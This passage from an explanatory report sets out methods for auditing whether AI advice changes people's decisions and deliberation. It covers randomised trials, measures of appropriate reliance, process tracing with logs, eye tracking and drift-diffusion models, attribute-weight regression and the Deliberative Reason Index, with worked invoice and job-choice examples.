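The researchers recruited only people who already used chatbots daily, so the study left out people who avoid chatbots because of their errors. It therefore can't show that most people care more about agency than accuracy. Google funded the research, and its employees led the writing. The fieldwork took place between April and July 2025, when few people used AI agents. Beacock and colleagues caution that some of the gains may be illusory, or may come with a loss of abilities that people will need later.

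### What an auditor would need to find out

Each account directs an auditor to different facts.

| Account | Facts to establish |
|---|---|
| Bracker and van Woudenberg: autonomy in degrees | What the person can do without the AI, what evidence they had for trusting it, and whether they used their own skills on this question |
| Buijsman and colleagues: competence and authentic values | Whether the person notices when the AI fails, whether their values changed, and whether they knew |
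| Coeckelbergh: control over revision | Whether the person changes the belief when they meet good evidence against it, and how much harder AI has made this |
| Guingrich and colleagues: belief offloading | Whether the person would have formed the belief without the AI, whether they act on it, and whether it lasts |
| Koralus: support for inquiry | Whether the judgment survives relevant questions, including those the AI did not raise |
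| Rational persuasion | Whether good reasons move the person more than bad ones, and whether they know who is trying to influence them |
| Lange: conditional deference | How accurate the AI is on this kind of question, what the person knows about its accuracy, and whether they stop deferring when they should |

An auditor can observe some of these facts fairly easily. The auditor could tell Ruth and Amir about the ten-year rule and see who reconsiders, or ask them both questions that an independent pensions adviser had written beforehand. *Situating Vulnerability* also recommends checking whether alternatives were really available and whether the person could disagree. The person's agreement or satisfaction alone would not establish either.

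Authentic values are the hardest to test. An auditor can measure whether Amir cares more about security than he did before, and can tell him that the assistant may have caused the change. If he then says he is happy with the change, that is some evidence that the value is his own. But the influence that changed the value may also have made him happy with the change.

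## How can an experiment show that AI changed a decision, and whether it helped?

To find out whether an AI changed a decision, an auditor needs to know what the person would have decided without it, which nobody can observe directly. Amir joined the guaranteed pension scheme after reading one line of an assistant's advice, but he might have joined anyway. Researchers call the decision he would have made without the assistant a counterfactual. An experiment can estimate the average difference an AI makes by randomly assigning people to decide with or without it and comparing the two groups, but it can't show what Amir himself would have done.

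Suppose the hospital is considering an AI assistant that labels suppliers' invoices as genuine or fraudulent, and asks Ruth to test it with the staff. She uses old invoices that the hospital has since investigated, so she knows which judgments are right.

### Randomising access and advice

In the simplest design, a random half of the staff get the assistant. If they judge 74% of the invoices correctly and the other half judge 65% correctly, the best estimate is that access raised accuracy by nine percentage points, or 18 more correct decisions in every 200. But Ruth can't tell whether the assistant corrected 18 mistakes and caused none, or corrected 30 and caused 12.

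She would lose the benefit of randomisation if she compared staff who opened the assistant with staff who had access but ignored it, because people who ask for help may be finding the invoices harder. She also has to decide what "without the AI" means. If staff would normally phone the supplier or ask a colleague, the comparison group should be free to do so. If some of that group quietly use their own chatbot, the assistant will seem to make less difference than it does.

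Ruth can measure the effects of good and bad advice separately by using seeded errors, randomly assigning whether a person sees right advice, wrong advice or no advice on each invoice. Randomising access alone wouldn't separate these effects. Nor would comparing the cases the AI happens to get right with those it gets wrong, because the AI may fail on invoices that people also find hard. Suppose staff are right 65% of the time without advice, 80% with right advice and 45% with wrong advice. Right advice then raises accuracy by 15 percentage points and wrong advice lowers it by 20. Without the no-advice cases, Ruth would see only the 35-point gap between right and wrong advice and couldn't tell how much of it was harm.

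Shaw and Nave randomised accuracy in this way in their puzzle experiments. Marcoccia and colleagues used advice that was almost entirely wrong, so their experiments can't show what good advice would do. In their second experiment, they prepared three wrong replies to each film question and showed people one at random, so the result did not depend on the wording of a single reply.

When a question has no right answer, researchers can randomise which side the AI takes and compare the decisions people reach. They can also vary the AI's reasons independently of its recommendation. For their study of which advisers people prefer, Park and colleagues wrote four replies to each dilemma, pairing each of the two possible recommendations with each of the two conflicting values. They then asked 42 people who had not seen the intended labels to identify what each reply recommended and which value it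 appealed to. This tested whether readers could tell the reasons apart, which they must be able to do for an experiment on reasons to work.

Experiments on AI conversations also need a control group that chats with the AI about something unrelated, because talking to a chatbot for 20 minutes could cheer people up, tire them or make them trust it more, whatever it says about the decision. Suppose 50% of staff choose the guaranteed pension scheme with no conversation, 52% after chatting with an AI about hobbies, and 60% after discussing pensions with it. Chatting itself accounts for two percentage points of the increase, and discussing pensions accounts for the other eight. Luettgau and colleagues' UK trial had a group that chatted about hobbies but no group without a chatbot, so it could estimate the effect of discussing a personal problem but not the effect of chatting itself.

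### Asking for a judgment before the advice

To see which decisions the AI changed, Ruth can use the judge-advisor design and have staff judge each invoice before and after they see the advice. If someone moves from "genuine" to "fraudulent" after the AI says "fraudulent", the advice is the likely cause. People also change their minds on a second look, so some staff should answer twice without any advice.

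*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured whether people relied on AI when they should, and 20 of them asked participants for a first decision.

Asking people for a first judgment changes the deliberation that researchers want to measure. Buçinca and colleagues used this as one way to make people think, since people who answer first have to find some reasons of their own. People may also defend their first answer simply because they gave it. Most chatbot users ask the AI before they have committed to an answer, so experiments that require a first answer may underestimate how readily people follow AI in everyday life.

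Fogliato and colleagues checked for this in an experiment where participants predicted whether criminal defendants would be arrested again. Some made a first prediction before seeing an AI's, and others predicted only with the AI's on the screen. The researchers found no clear difference in accuracy between the groups. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the data in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* and found two small differences that partly cancelled out. People who predicted first relied on the AI closer to the right amount overall, but they were slightly worse at picking out the cases in which to follow it. Ruth could ask a random half of the staff for a first judgment. Comparing their first and final answers would show which decisions changed, and comparing their final answers with the other half's would show how much being asked for a first judgment affected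 the result.

### Two measures of appropriate reliance

A first judgment makes it possible to measure appropriate reliance, which means following AI advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed two measures that many later studies have adopted:

relative AI reliance = cases where the person switches to the right answer / cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right

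relative self-reliance = cases where the person keeps the right answer / cases where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong

Suppose the pharmacy's office staff make 200 decisions about invoices. Their first judgment and the AI's advice are both right in 110 cases and both wrong in 30. In 40 cases the staff are wrong at first and the AI is right, and they switch to the AI's answer in 30 of these. In the other 20 the staff are right at first and the AI is wrong, and they keep their answer in eight and switch in 12. The AI's advice has therefore corrected 30 mistakes and caused 12, for a net gain of 18 correct decisions.

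The catering staff judge the same invoices and start with the same number of right answers, but they are more stubborn.

| | Pharmacy staff | Catering staff |
|---|---|---|
| Relative AI reliance | 30 / 40 = 0.75 | 20 / 40 = 0.50 |
| Relative self-reliance | 8 / 20 = 0.40 | 18 / 20 = 0.90 |
| Net gain in correct decisions | 30 − 12 = 18 | 20 − 2 = 18 |
| Accuracy before and after advice | 65%, then 74% | 65%, then 74% |

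The two offices have the same overall accuracy, although the pharmacy staff gave up six times as many right answers. The difference would matter if fraudsters learned to fool the AI. Suppose it were right in only 20 of the 60 disagreements and wrong in the other 40. If staff followed right and wrong advice at the same rates as before, the pharmacy would have a net loss of nine correct decisions (15 gained, 24 lost), while catering would still have a net gain of six (10 gained, 4 lost).

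Real experiments show similar trade-offs. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people shown example-based explanations switched to right advice more often than people shown feature-based ones, but were worse at resisting wrong advice than people shown no explanation. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that explanations raised appropriate reliance overall by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, but people corrected wrong advice no more often with explanations (37.7%) than without them (40.0%).

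The two measures have to be read together, as Schemmer and colleagues' own experiment shows. They asked 200 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, before and after seeing an AI's answer. For half of them, the AI also highlighted the words that had influenced its answer.

| | AI's answer only | Answer with highlighted words |
|---|---|---|
| Relative AI reliance | 29.6% | 38.9% |
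| Relative self-reliance | 71.9% | 69.5% |
| Right before advice | 55.5% | 53.9% |
| Right after advice | 53.9% | 56.3% |

People switched to right advice 29.6% of the time and to wrong advice 28.1% of the time, so they were hardly distinguishing between the two. Schemmer and colleagues took the other 71.9%, where people held firm against wrong advice, as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice, but they look self-reliant mainly because they seldom switched at all. People who saw the highlighted words did somewhat better, switching to 38.9% of right answers and 30.5% of wrong ones, though the evidence that highlighting increased switching to right answers was borderline.

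Both measures leave out cases in which the person and the AI agree from the start. Schemmer and colleagues exclude these because nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI or on their own judgment. An older method counts every wrong final answer that matches wrong advice as over-reliance. By that method, the pharmacy staff over-relied in 42 of the 50 cases where the AI was wrong (84%), assuming they kept the 30 wrong answers they already shared with it. By Schemmer and colleagues' method, they over-relied in 12 of the other 20 (60%). Raees and Papangelis found that ten of their 22 studies used the older method and ten used Schemmer and colleagues', so figures for "over-reliance" from different papers may not be comparable. Excluding agreement can also miss some of the AI's influence. An employee who was about to check a doubtful invoice might stop when the AI agreed with her, and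 neither measure would count that.

Using only cases of disagreement also shrinks the sample. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) had only 206 usable decisions, from 27 people, for one such analysis. In Ruth's test, 20 of the pharmacy's 200 decisions could be used to measure self-reliance, so the score of 0.40 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.6. The range is wider if the same few people made most of the mistakes.

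Asking staff how much they rely on the AI is a poor substitute for an experiment, though it is easier. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.425 between how much people said they relied on an AI and how often they followed it, so their answers accounted for only about 18% of the variation in their behavior.

### Comparing people with an ideal user

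Following advice that turns out to be wrong can still be good judgment. Someone who takes an umbrella after a forecast of likely rain has decided sensibly even if the day stays dry. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, use this example to argue that researchers should judge a decision by the information the person had. Relative self-reliance is based on the outcome instead, so an employee who follows an AI that is nearly always right scores worse when the AI happens to be wrong.

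Guo and colleagues compare people with an ideal user who sees the same case, the person's first judgment and the AI's advice. The ideal user also knows how often the person and the AI are each right in cases of that kind, and when they disagree, follows whichever is more likely to be right.

Suppose 30 of the 60 disagreements over invoices concern regular suppliers, and the AI is right about all of them. The other 30 concern new suppliers, and the AI is right about ten and the user's first judgment about 20. An ideal user would follow the AI on regular suppliers and keep their first judgment on new ones, getting 30 + 20 = 50 right. A user who always followed the AI would get 40 right.

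The pharmacy staff got 38 right (30 + 8), and so did the catering staff (20 + 18). To find out why both fell short, Guo and colleagues calculate how well an ideal user would do if they had to follow the AI as often as the real people did. The pharmacy staff followed it 42 times. An ideal user who had to do the same would follow it on all 30 regular suppliers and on 12 of the new ones, and would expect to get 30 + 4 + 12 = 46 right. The catering staff followed it 22 times. An ideal user who had to do the same would follow it only on regular suppliers and get 22 + 20 = 42 right.

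| Number of the 60 disagreements | Pharmacy staff | Catering staff |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI (ideal: 30) | 42 | 22 |
| Right | 38 | 38 |
| Right for an ideal user who follows the AI as often | 46 | 42 |
| Right for an ideal user | 50 | 50 |
| Lost by following the AI too much or too little | 4 | 8 |
| Lost by following it in the wrong cases | 8 | 4 |

Guo and colleagues distinguish between reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too much or too little, and discrimination loss, which comes from following it in the wrong cases. The catering staff mostly need to learn that the AI is better than they think. The pharmacy staff follow it too often, but telling them to trust it less would recover at most four decisions. They would gain more from learning that it is unreliable about new suppliers.

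Guo and colleagues applied this method to the law-school logic questions from Bansal and colleagues' experiment on explanations. Participants followed the AI somewhat too often, but this hurt their performance very little. Nearly all of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. If that is right, explanations should help people see where an AI is likely to fail, instead of raising or lowering their trust in general.

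The method depends on knowing how well an ideal user could have done, which is hard to establish when every case is a different text. In their main analysis, Guo and colleagues treated each case as unique, so the ideal user in effect knew the right answer. This exaggerates the discrimination loss, though they report that their conclusions held when they grouped similar cases. The method also assumes that people choose either their own answer or the AI's, so it can't account for the sepsis physicians who rejected a poor recommendation and chose a neighbouring treatment.

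An auditor can also use the ideal user to check whether an experiment is worth running. In an earlier hotel-review study by Lai and Tan, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal user would have gained little by combining their judgments with the AI's. Guo and colleagues conclude that the study was poorly suited to testing whether people and AI do better together. Ruth could calculate the potential gain from a small pilot.

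People can behave like an ideal user only if the researchers give them enough information. Hullman and colleagues examined 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions. In 39 of them, the researchers concluded that people had decided badly in some way. Only ten of those 39 studies gave participants enough information, in at least one version of the experiment, for a perfectly rational person to work out the best decision. Participants need to know how the researchers will score their answers and have some evidence of how often the AI is right. Without this information, they may be making sensible guesses about a different problem from the one the researchers intended.

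### Planted errors, small stakes, paid participants and old models

Real errors can be rare, so researchers usually add more to get enough cases. Schemmer and colleagues' AI was normally right on 86% of hotel reviews, but they selected the reviews so that it was right on only half. They did not tell participants how accurate it was. People judging those reviews on their own were right slightly more than half the time, so a participant who couldn't tell good advice from bad would have done best by never switching to the AI's answer.

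The planted error rate can reverse the verdict. People who saw only the AI's answer lost 1.6 points of accuracy by taking its advice. Now suppose the AI had been right 86% of the time, its errors had been unrelated to theirs, and they had switched at the same rates. Of every 100 reviews, they would have corrected about 11 mistakes and made about two new ones:

(44.5 × 0.86 × 0.296) − (55.5 × 0.14 × 0.281) ≈ 9

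They would have gained about nine points but still scored far below the AI. The same behaviour looks like slightly too much reliance when the AI is right half the time and far too little when it is right 86% of the time.

A good audit therefore reports the AI's accuracy in both the experiment and ordinary use, and recalculates the experiment's result for ordinary use. The recalculation assumes that people respond to an error in the same way whether errors are common or rare. To test this, Ruth could give some staff an assistant that is wrong on half the invoices and others one that is wrong on a tenth, then compare what share of the mistakes each group catches.

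Stakes in these experiments are usually small. Schemmer and colleagues paid 12 cents for each correct answer, and Marcoccia and colleagues paid or charged 10 cents. Even these sums can change behaviour if people keep them in mind. When Marcoccia and colleagues mentioned the money only at the start, people did not say "I don't know" significantly more often, but they did in the next experiment, which reminded them of the money before every question. Someone approving a real £40,000 invoice might be more careful than participants in either study, but might also be busier. An audit should report what participants stood to lose from a mistake and what people would lose in real life. Ideally, it would also vary the stakes to see which way behaviour changes.

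Most participants are paid members of the public. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of their 22 studies used lay people or online workers, and that almost half used tasks unrelated to the participants' expertise. These participants may hurry, and they lack the knowledge that might help a professional notice a bad answer. The court trial of risk scores showed that researchers can test professionals at work, but this is slower, and they cannot plant errors in decisions about real defendants. Ruth can test the hospital's own staff because her invoices are old. If she had to use online workers, she would need to present the result as evidence about people new to invoices.

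AI models change faster than researchers can publish, so estimates of how access to an AI affects accuracy go out of date with the model. Stronger models than the one Marcoccia and colleagues used could already answer many of their film questions. Estimates of how people respond to a wrong answer may last longer, at least until newer models become more persuasive or people learn to expect fewer errors. Seven of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review simulated the AI, which makes their results less dependent on a particular model but also makes the studies less like ordinary use.

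An auditor also cannot assume that a better model will lead to better decisions. *Does AI Help or Harm?* proves that in some decisions, as advice becomes more informative, the quality of people's choices first falls and then rises, as it did in Ruth's pension example. An audit should record the model's version, its instructions, the date and every reply. When the hospital updates its assistant, Ruth can run the old invoices through the new version to see how its accuracy has changed. She would have to test the staff again to learn whether they still catch its mistakes.

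Researchers could also choose to report whichever of the many measures makes the AI look best. Of the 22 studies, 16 reported the accuracy of final decisions, ten reported relative AI reliance and nine reported relative self-reliance. *More Isn't Always Better* sets a better example by reporting both reliance measures, overall accuracy, accuracy when the person and the AI first disagreed, and how often people switched. Ruth should choose her main measure before she collects data. She should also publish how many decisions fell into each combination of first judgment, advice and final answer. With two possible answers there are only eight combinations, and readers can calculate the other measures from those counts.

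## How can an auditor observe the deliberation itself?

The measures in Ruth's invoice test can't show whether an employee checked the assistant's label or copied it. Suppose Amir and another employee, Grace, both change an answer from "genuine" to "fraudulent" after seeing the label. Amir copies it, while Grace looks up the supplier and finds that its bank details changed last week.

To tell them apart, Ruth needs process tracing, which means recording the steps by which a person decides.

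### Logs of what people open

Ruth could put each fact about an invoice in an on-screen box that opens when clicked. The software would log which boxes people open, in what order and for how long. It would record that Grace opened the bank details after seeing the label and that Amir opened nothing. *Automatic Discovery and Description of Human Planning Strategies* (2021) describes an early version of this method, called Mouselab, in which people chose between gambles after uncovering the possible payoffs.

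The order in which people read information can be informative too. Someone comparing two job offers might read everything about one job and then everything about the other, or compare the salaries first and then the commutes. If a chatbot's table makes people switch from one approach to the other, an auditor can see the switch in the log even if they choose the same job.

*Guidance Source Matters* (2025) logged how many attributes of a dataset people explored while preparing and analysing it. The median was 16 for people without guidance, 20 for those who thought their guidance came from an AI or an expert, and 25 for those who thought it came from a group of analysts. Guidance attributed to an AI therefore doesn't seem to have narrowed what people looked at, though the study calls these differences only suggestive.

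Logs can't show what people did with the information they opened. *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025) found that people spent longer on an AI's answer when it came with links to sources, but they could have spent the extra time checking the answer or reading a longer page. People can also choose without opening anything. *Attention Overload* (2021) analyses an experiment in which participants could reveal the price and travel time of different ways to travel. Even with four options, they revealed nothing in 54% of their choices.

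*Does AI Help or Harm?* shows with a model that people with good advice may sensibly look up less information, so a short log doesn't prove poor thinking either.

### Thinking aloud and written reasons

Sivaraman and colleagues had the sepsis physicians think aloud as they decided, which revealed influence that didn't show in the final decisions. But talking takes time and may make people more careful, and some thoughts pass too quickly to put into words.

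An auditor can instead ask people afterwards how they decided. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) did this and counted how many people mentioned the AI. About 38% mentioned it when the AI gave only a recommendation, compared with 50% to 53% in three groups whose AI gave evidence. These differences were not statistically significant. Even if they had been, they would not have shown whether a recommendation alone influenced people less, or influenced them just as much without their noticing or admitting it.

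Replaying a decision can help people remember it. In *Eye-tracking metrics for estimating workload and characterizing errors in conflict detection*, 13 air-traffic controllers who had worked without AI advice watched videos of their eye movements and explained what they had been doing. Such a video can remind a controller that she looked at an aircraft, but she could still invent her reason for looking.

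### Eye and mouse tracking

An eye tracker records where people look and for how long, so it can detect checking that involves no clicks. In *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking*, Han, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 56 medical students and doctors as they judged whether 24 chest X-rays showed fluid around the lungs. Each X-ray came with an AI recommendation, and six of the 24 recommendations were wrong. Half the participants could also open a card with instructions on which part of the X-ray to check.

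When the AI was wrong, participants who had the card looked back and forth between the recommendation and the X-ray 8.5 times on average, compared with 6.0 times for those without it. They also looked at the X-ray for longer (5.1 seconds compared with 4.3), but spent about the same share of their time on it.

Han and colleagues also logged whether people zoomed in, inspected part of the image or opened the card, and combined these logs with people's final answers. The second and fourth rows below follow from the study's figures by subtraction.

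| Response to wrong advice | Without the card | With the card |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted it with no logged check | 37.5% | 31.0% |
| Checked, then accepted it | 11.3% | 12.5% |
| Checked, then rejected it | 17.3% | 25.0% |
| Rejected it with no logged check | 33.9% | 31.5% |

The last row shows how much a log of actions can miss. Participants rejected about a third of the wrong recommendations without any logged check, and many of them had probably just looked at the X-ray and disagreed. The table also overstates the card's effect on checking, because opening the card counted as a check and only half the participants had a card.

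People can also look at information without understanding it, and they can check advice against information they remember. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) asked 38 physicians to treat a mannequin for sepsis in a simulated ward. The physicians examined the patient, chose drug doses, and then saw an AI's recommendation. They looked at unsafe recommendations 37% more often than safe ones, but did not look back at the patient's chart or monitor more often when the advice was unsafe. Festor and colleagues take this to mean that the physicians did not investigate why the advice might be unsafe. But the physicians had just read the chart and could have compared the advice with what they remembered. They said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones, so they were clearly distinguishing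 between them somehow.

Eye tracking is also hard outside a laboratory. Festor and colleagues got usable data from only 19 of their 38 physicians. Recording where people hold the mouse is an easier substitute. Martijn Willemsen, who developed a tool for this, argues in *Report from Dagstuhl Seminar 23031* (2023) that simple click records reveal too little about how people think and that hovering can reveal more. Mouse tracking works best when people must hover over a box to read it, since otherwise they may look at one place while the mouse is in another.

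### Response times and the drift-diffusion model

Response times are the easiest process data to collect, but an average is hard to interpret. If staff answer faster with an AI, they might be checking less, or the AI might be pointing them to the right evidence. The drift-diffusion model can help separate these explanations by analysing people's choices and response times together. It assumes that a person accumulates noisy evidence until it reaches a threshold for one of two answers.

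In a simplified version of this process, Grace judges whether an invoice is fraudulent by considering one clue at a time. Each clue has a 60% chance of pointing to the right answer. She starts at 0, adds 1 for a clue that suggests fraud and subtracts 1 for a clue that suggests the invoice is genuine. She answers "fraudulent" if she reaches +3 and "genuine" if she reaches −3. She will be right 77% of the time and will use an average of 8.1 clues.

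In the full model, evidence arrives continuously instead of in separate clues. The drift rate is the average speed at which evidence builds up towards an answer. The model also allows for time spent on things other than weighing evidence, such as reading the screen and pressing a key. *Knowing When to Move* (2026), a review of such models in traffic research, calls this non-decision time.

Now suppose the AI labels the invoice "fraudulent" before Grace starts. The label could affect her in three ways:

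- It could shift her starting point, so that she begins at +1.
- It could change the rate at which evidence accumulates. Perhaps she reads everything more suspiciously, so that each clue is five percentage points more likely to count towards fraud.
- It could lower her threshold, so that she answers at +2 or −2.

| | Says "fraudulent" when the label is right | Says "fraudulent" when the label is wrong | Average clues (label right / wrong) |
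|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 77% | 23% | 8.1 / 8.1 |
| Shifted starting point | 88% | 39% | 6.4 / 8.3 |
| Changed rate | 86% | 35% | 7.3 / 8.8 |
| Lower threshold | 69% | 31% | 3.8 / 3.8 |

(The "No AI" row gives her answers on the same invoices without the label.)

The lower threshold is easy to recognise because Grace answers much faster and makes more mistakes but doesn't favour the AI's answer. The other two changes produce similar answers, but Ruth can tell them apart by comparing Grace's fast answers with her slow ones.

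If the label shifted her starting point, its influence fades as she takes in more evidence. She agrees with a wrong label in all the answers she gives after two clues, 37% of those after four, 27% after six, and 23% after ten, where the 23% is the same as without AI. If the label changed the rate, she agrees with a wrong label 35% of the time however long she takes. *Perceptual bias is reduced with longer reaction times during visual discrimination* found the fading pattern in people who expected one answer to be more likely than the other, and a shifted starting point explained it well.

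Studies of advice have found different effects. *An illustrative guide to expressing cognitive theories using evidence accumulation modelling* describes experiments by Strickland and colleagues in which participants judged whether two aircraft would fly too close together, with and without a recommendation from an automated aid. The advice changed the rate at which evidence built up, mostly by slowing it for the answer the aid advised against. When the aid was more reliable than the participants, its advice also began to speed up the build-up for the answer it recommended.

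*Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support* (van Maanen, Bachmann and colleagues, 2025) compared AI advice with human advice about whether X-rays showed a broken bone, in two experiments with 46 people each. Participants took 90 milliseconds longer to respond to AI advice in one experiment and 47 milliseconds longer in the other. The researchers fitted a related model, in which evidence for each answer builds up separately and the person gives whichever answer reaches its threshold first. They concluded that people set a higher threshold for AI advice, but that evidence built up at the same rate for both sources.

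The evidence for the higher threshold was weaker in the second experiment, and the effect was small in both. Participants had a much larger bias towards agreeing with advice, whether it came from a human or an AI. This bias was at least partly sensible, because the advice was right 60% to 67% of the time. The experiments compared AI advice with human advice and had no condition without advice, so they don't measure how AI advice changes a decision that people would otherwise make alone.

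Xu and colleagues claim that fluent AI answers push people's starting point dangerously close to acceptance, but they report no data on this. The large bias towards agreeing in van Maanen and colleagues' experiments fits their claim, except that human advice also produced it. Results from the model also aren't always clear. *Prior information use and response caution in perceptual decision-making* notes that earlier studies found expectations shift the starting point, but in its own best-fitting model, expectations changed both the starting point and the rate.

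The method needs many quick, similar decisions. In van Maanen and colleagues' study, each participant made 392 in under half an hour. Ruth could use the method for invoices, but not to find out how a chatbot influenced her deliberation during the week she spent choosing between two jobs.

### Recovering the weight of each attribute

For a choice like Ruth's between the two jobs, an auditor can ask whether AI changed how much salary and commute mattered. The auditor could have her choose between many pairs of invented jobs and work out from her choices how much weight she gives each factor, because asking her directly would only reveal how much weight she believes she gives them.

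Suppose that when two jobs have the same commute and one pays £10,000 more, she picks the better-paid job 73% of the time. Those are odds of about 2.7 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 2.7 is about 1, so each extra £1,000 adds about 0.1 to the log-odds. When the pay is the same and one job is an hour further away, she picks the distant job 29% of the time, so the extra hour subtracts about 0.9. Logistic regression estimates both weights at once from pairs that differ in both ways:

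log-odds of choosing the distant job = 0.1 × extra pay in £1,000s − 0.9 × extra hours each way

The software firm pays £12,000 more and is two hours away, so the log-odds that she chooses it are 1.2 − 1.8 = −0.6, or a 35% chance. Suppose the auditor finds different weights when a chatbot helps her.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on each extra £1,000 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Weight on each extra hour | −0.9 | −0.6 |
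| Extra pay that makes up for an hour | £9,000 | £4,000 |
| Chance of choosing the software firm | 35% | 65% |

The third row best measures how she trades one attribute against the other. If the chatbot only made her choices more consistent, both weights would grow by the same factor and an hour would still be worth £9,000 to her.

The auditor can't yet tell from these weights whether Ruth is reasoning or copying. If the chatbot usually recommends the better-paid job and she follows the recommendation without thinking, she will appear to care more about salary. To tell the two apart, the auditor can randomise which job the chatbot recommends and add the recommendation to the equation as a third attribute. If the recommendation gets a large weight and the weights on salary and commute stay the same, Ruth is following the recommendation. If those two weights change, the chatbot has altered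 how she trades salary against commute. *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2020) similarly models an AI-assisted decision as a possibly biased combination of the AI's output and the person's own evidence.

Pay and commute must vary independently, because if the better-paid job were always further away, the regression couldn't separate their effects. A factor left out of the equation, such as living near Ruth's parents, can distort the result if it correlates with an attribute that is included. It may be better to compare two randomly chosen groups of people, because Ruth might carry what the chatbot told her into her unaided choices.

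If someone always chose a hospital job over another job, her choices would show which one she preferred but not how strongly. Her response times could help show the strength of her preference, because people tend to choose faster when they have a strong one. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) uses response times to learn people's preferences, but notes that this raises concerns about privacy and manipulation.

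### The Deliberative Reason Index

When a group deliberates, an auditor can also check whether its members' conclusions fit their reasons. The Deliberative Reason Index tests whether people who agree on the considerations also agree on what to do. Political scientists developed it for citizens' assemblies, in which randomly selected members of the public discuss a policy question. Participants rate statements about the topic and rank the policy options before and after the discussion.

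For each pair of people, researchers calculate two correlations, one between their ratings of the considerations and one between their rankings of the options. Each runs from −1 (complete opposites) to 1 (identical order). The index is then:

index = 1 − 2 × the average gap between a pair's two correlations

Suppose Ruth, Amir and Grace have to advise the hospital on whether to buy the invoice assistant, hire another checker or change nothing. Ruth and Amir rank the considerations the same way, with cost first and staff skills last, while Grace ranks them in reverse. Ruth prefers buying the assistant, then hiring a checker, then changing nothing, and Grace's order is the reverse. Amir prefers hiring a checker, then buying the assistant, then changing nothing.

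| Pair | Agreement on considerations | Agreement on options at first | After Amir adopts Ruth's ranking | If Grace then gives in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth and Amir | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Ruth and Grace | −1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Amir and Grace | −1 | −0.5 | −1 | 1 |
| Index | | 0.33 | 1 | −1.67 |

At first, Amir shares Ruth's priorities but not her conclusion. If the discussion convinces him that the assistant best fits those priorities, the index rises to 1, although Grace still disagrees with them both. If Grace then gives in without changing her mind about what matters, the group is unanimous but the index falls to −1.67. (The paper that gives this formula says that the lowest possible score is −1, but its formula can produce lower ones.)

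That paper, *The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026), used the index to test whether language models can deliberate with one another. In each of 1,980 runs, five AI agents completed the survey twice on one of 12 topics from real citizens' assemblies. In two-thirds of the runs, they discussed the topic before answering again. The models included GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, which newer models have since overtaken.

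The AI discussions scored about as well as human ones on respect and justification (2.94 compared with 2.98 out of 4). But even with detailed instructions on how to deliberate, they raised the index by only about 0.03, with a margin of error that included zero, while the human assemblies raised it by 0.10. The largest gain, about 0.24, was on a local question about a bridge. On more ethically contested topics, such as begging, the index sometimes fell.

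The agents also started with about a third as much diversity of opinion as the human groups. In a pilot of 60 further discussions, Flechtner gave agents different values based on real participants' answers. This made them more diverse than the human groups, but the index did not improve.

Measuring diversity matters because the index can't detect copying. If Ruth, Amir and Grace all took their considerations and rankings from the same chatbot, they would score a perfect 1. The index also doesn't measure whether a group's shared beliefs are true.

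Flechtner's runs tested AI agents, so they don't show how AI assistance affects people. To find out, an auditor could randomly assign human groups to deliberate with or without an AI mediator and compare how the index changes in each group. Flechtner suggests a similar evaluation of the "Habermas Machine", an AI system that writes statements for a divided group to agree on. Its developers showed that participants ranked its statements highly, but not whether they had taken in one another's reasons.

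### Testing the methods

Staff who know that Ruth is recording their clicks may check more invoices than usual. Even a small addition to the task can change behaviour, as the confidence ratings may have done in Marcoccia and colleagues' film experiments. Ruth could give a random half of the staff an ordinary screen, with no closed boxes, eye tracker or request to think aloud, and compare their answers and total time with the other half's. Similar results would suggest the recording made little difference, although both groups would still know they were in a test.

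An auditor can also check people's stated reasons against causes that she controls. Suppose she randomises the AI's label, and a "fraudulent" label raises the share of staff who call an invoice fraudulent by 20 percentage points. If hardly anyone mentions the label when explaining their answer, many staff are leaving out something that influenced them. The comparison wouldn't show which staff had invented their reasons, or whether they had done so knowingly.

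Signals from the eyes and brain are hard to fake, but they don't measure how well someone is reasoning. Xu and colleagues note that complicated eye movements can indicate careful analysis or confusion. They propose also measuring pupil size and blood flow in the front of the brain, which might show how hard a person is working. But Grace could work hard on an invoice and still reason badly. The EEG study of essay writers has the same limit.

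*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* found no relationship between how often intensive-care physicians looked at an AI's explanations and how highly they rated those explanations. It concludes that researchers need more reliable gaze patterns before using them to classify people or predict their behaviour.

A more direct test of reasoning is to change what people find when they check. Ruth could make up some invoices and keep the AI's label the same for everyone, but show a random half of the staff bank details that match the supplier's records and the other half details that don't. If people open the details but give the same answers whichever version they see, they have looked at the evidence without using it.

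## What can be audited once an AI system is in everyday use?

Once an AI system is in everyday use, an auditor can rarely decide who gets its help and mostly has to work with the records it leaves, such as a chatbot's conversations or a workplace assistant's log of which recommendations staff accepted. These records cover real decisions by far more people than any experiment does, but they don't show what those people would have decided without the AI.

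### Rating 1.5 million conversations

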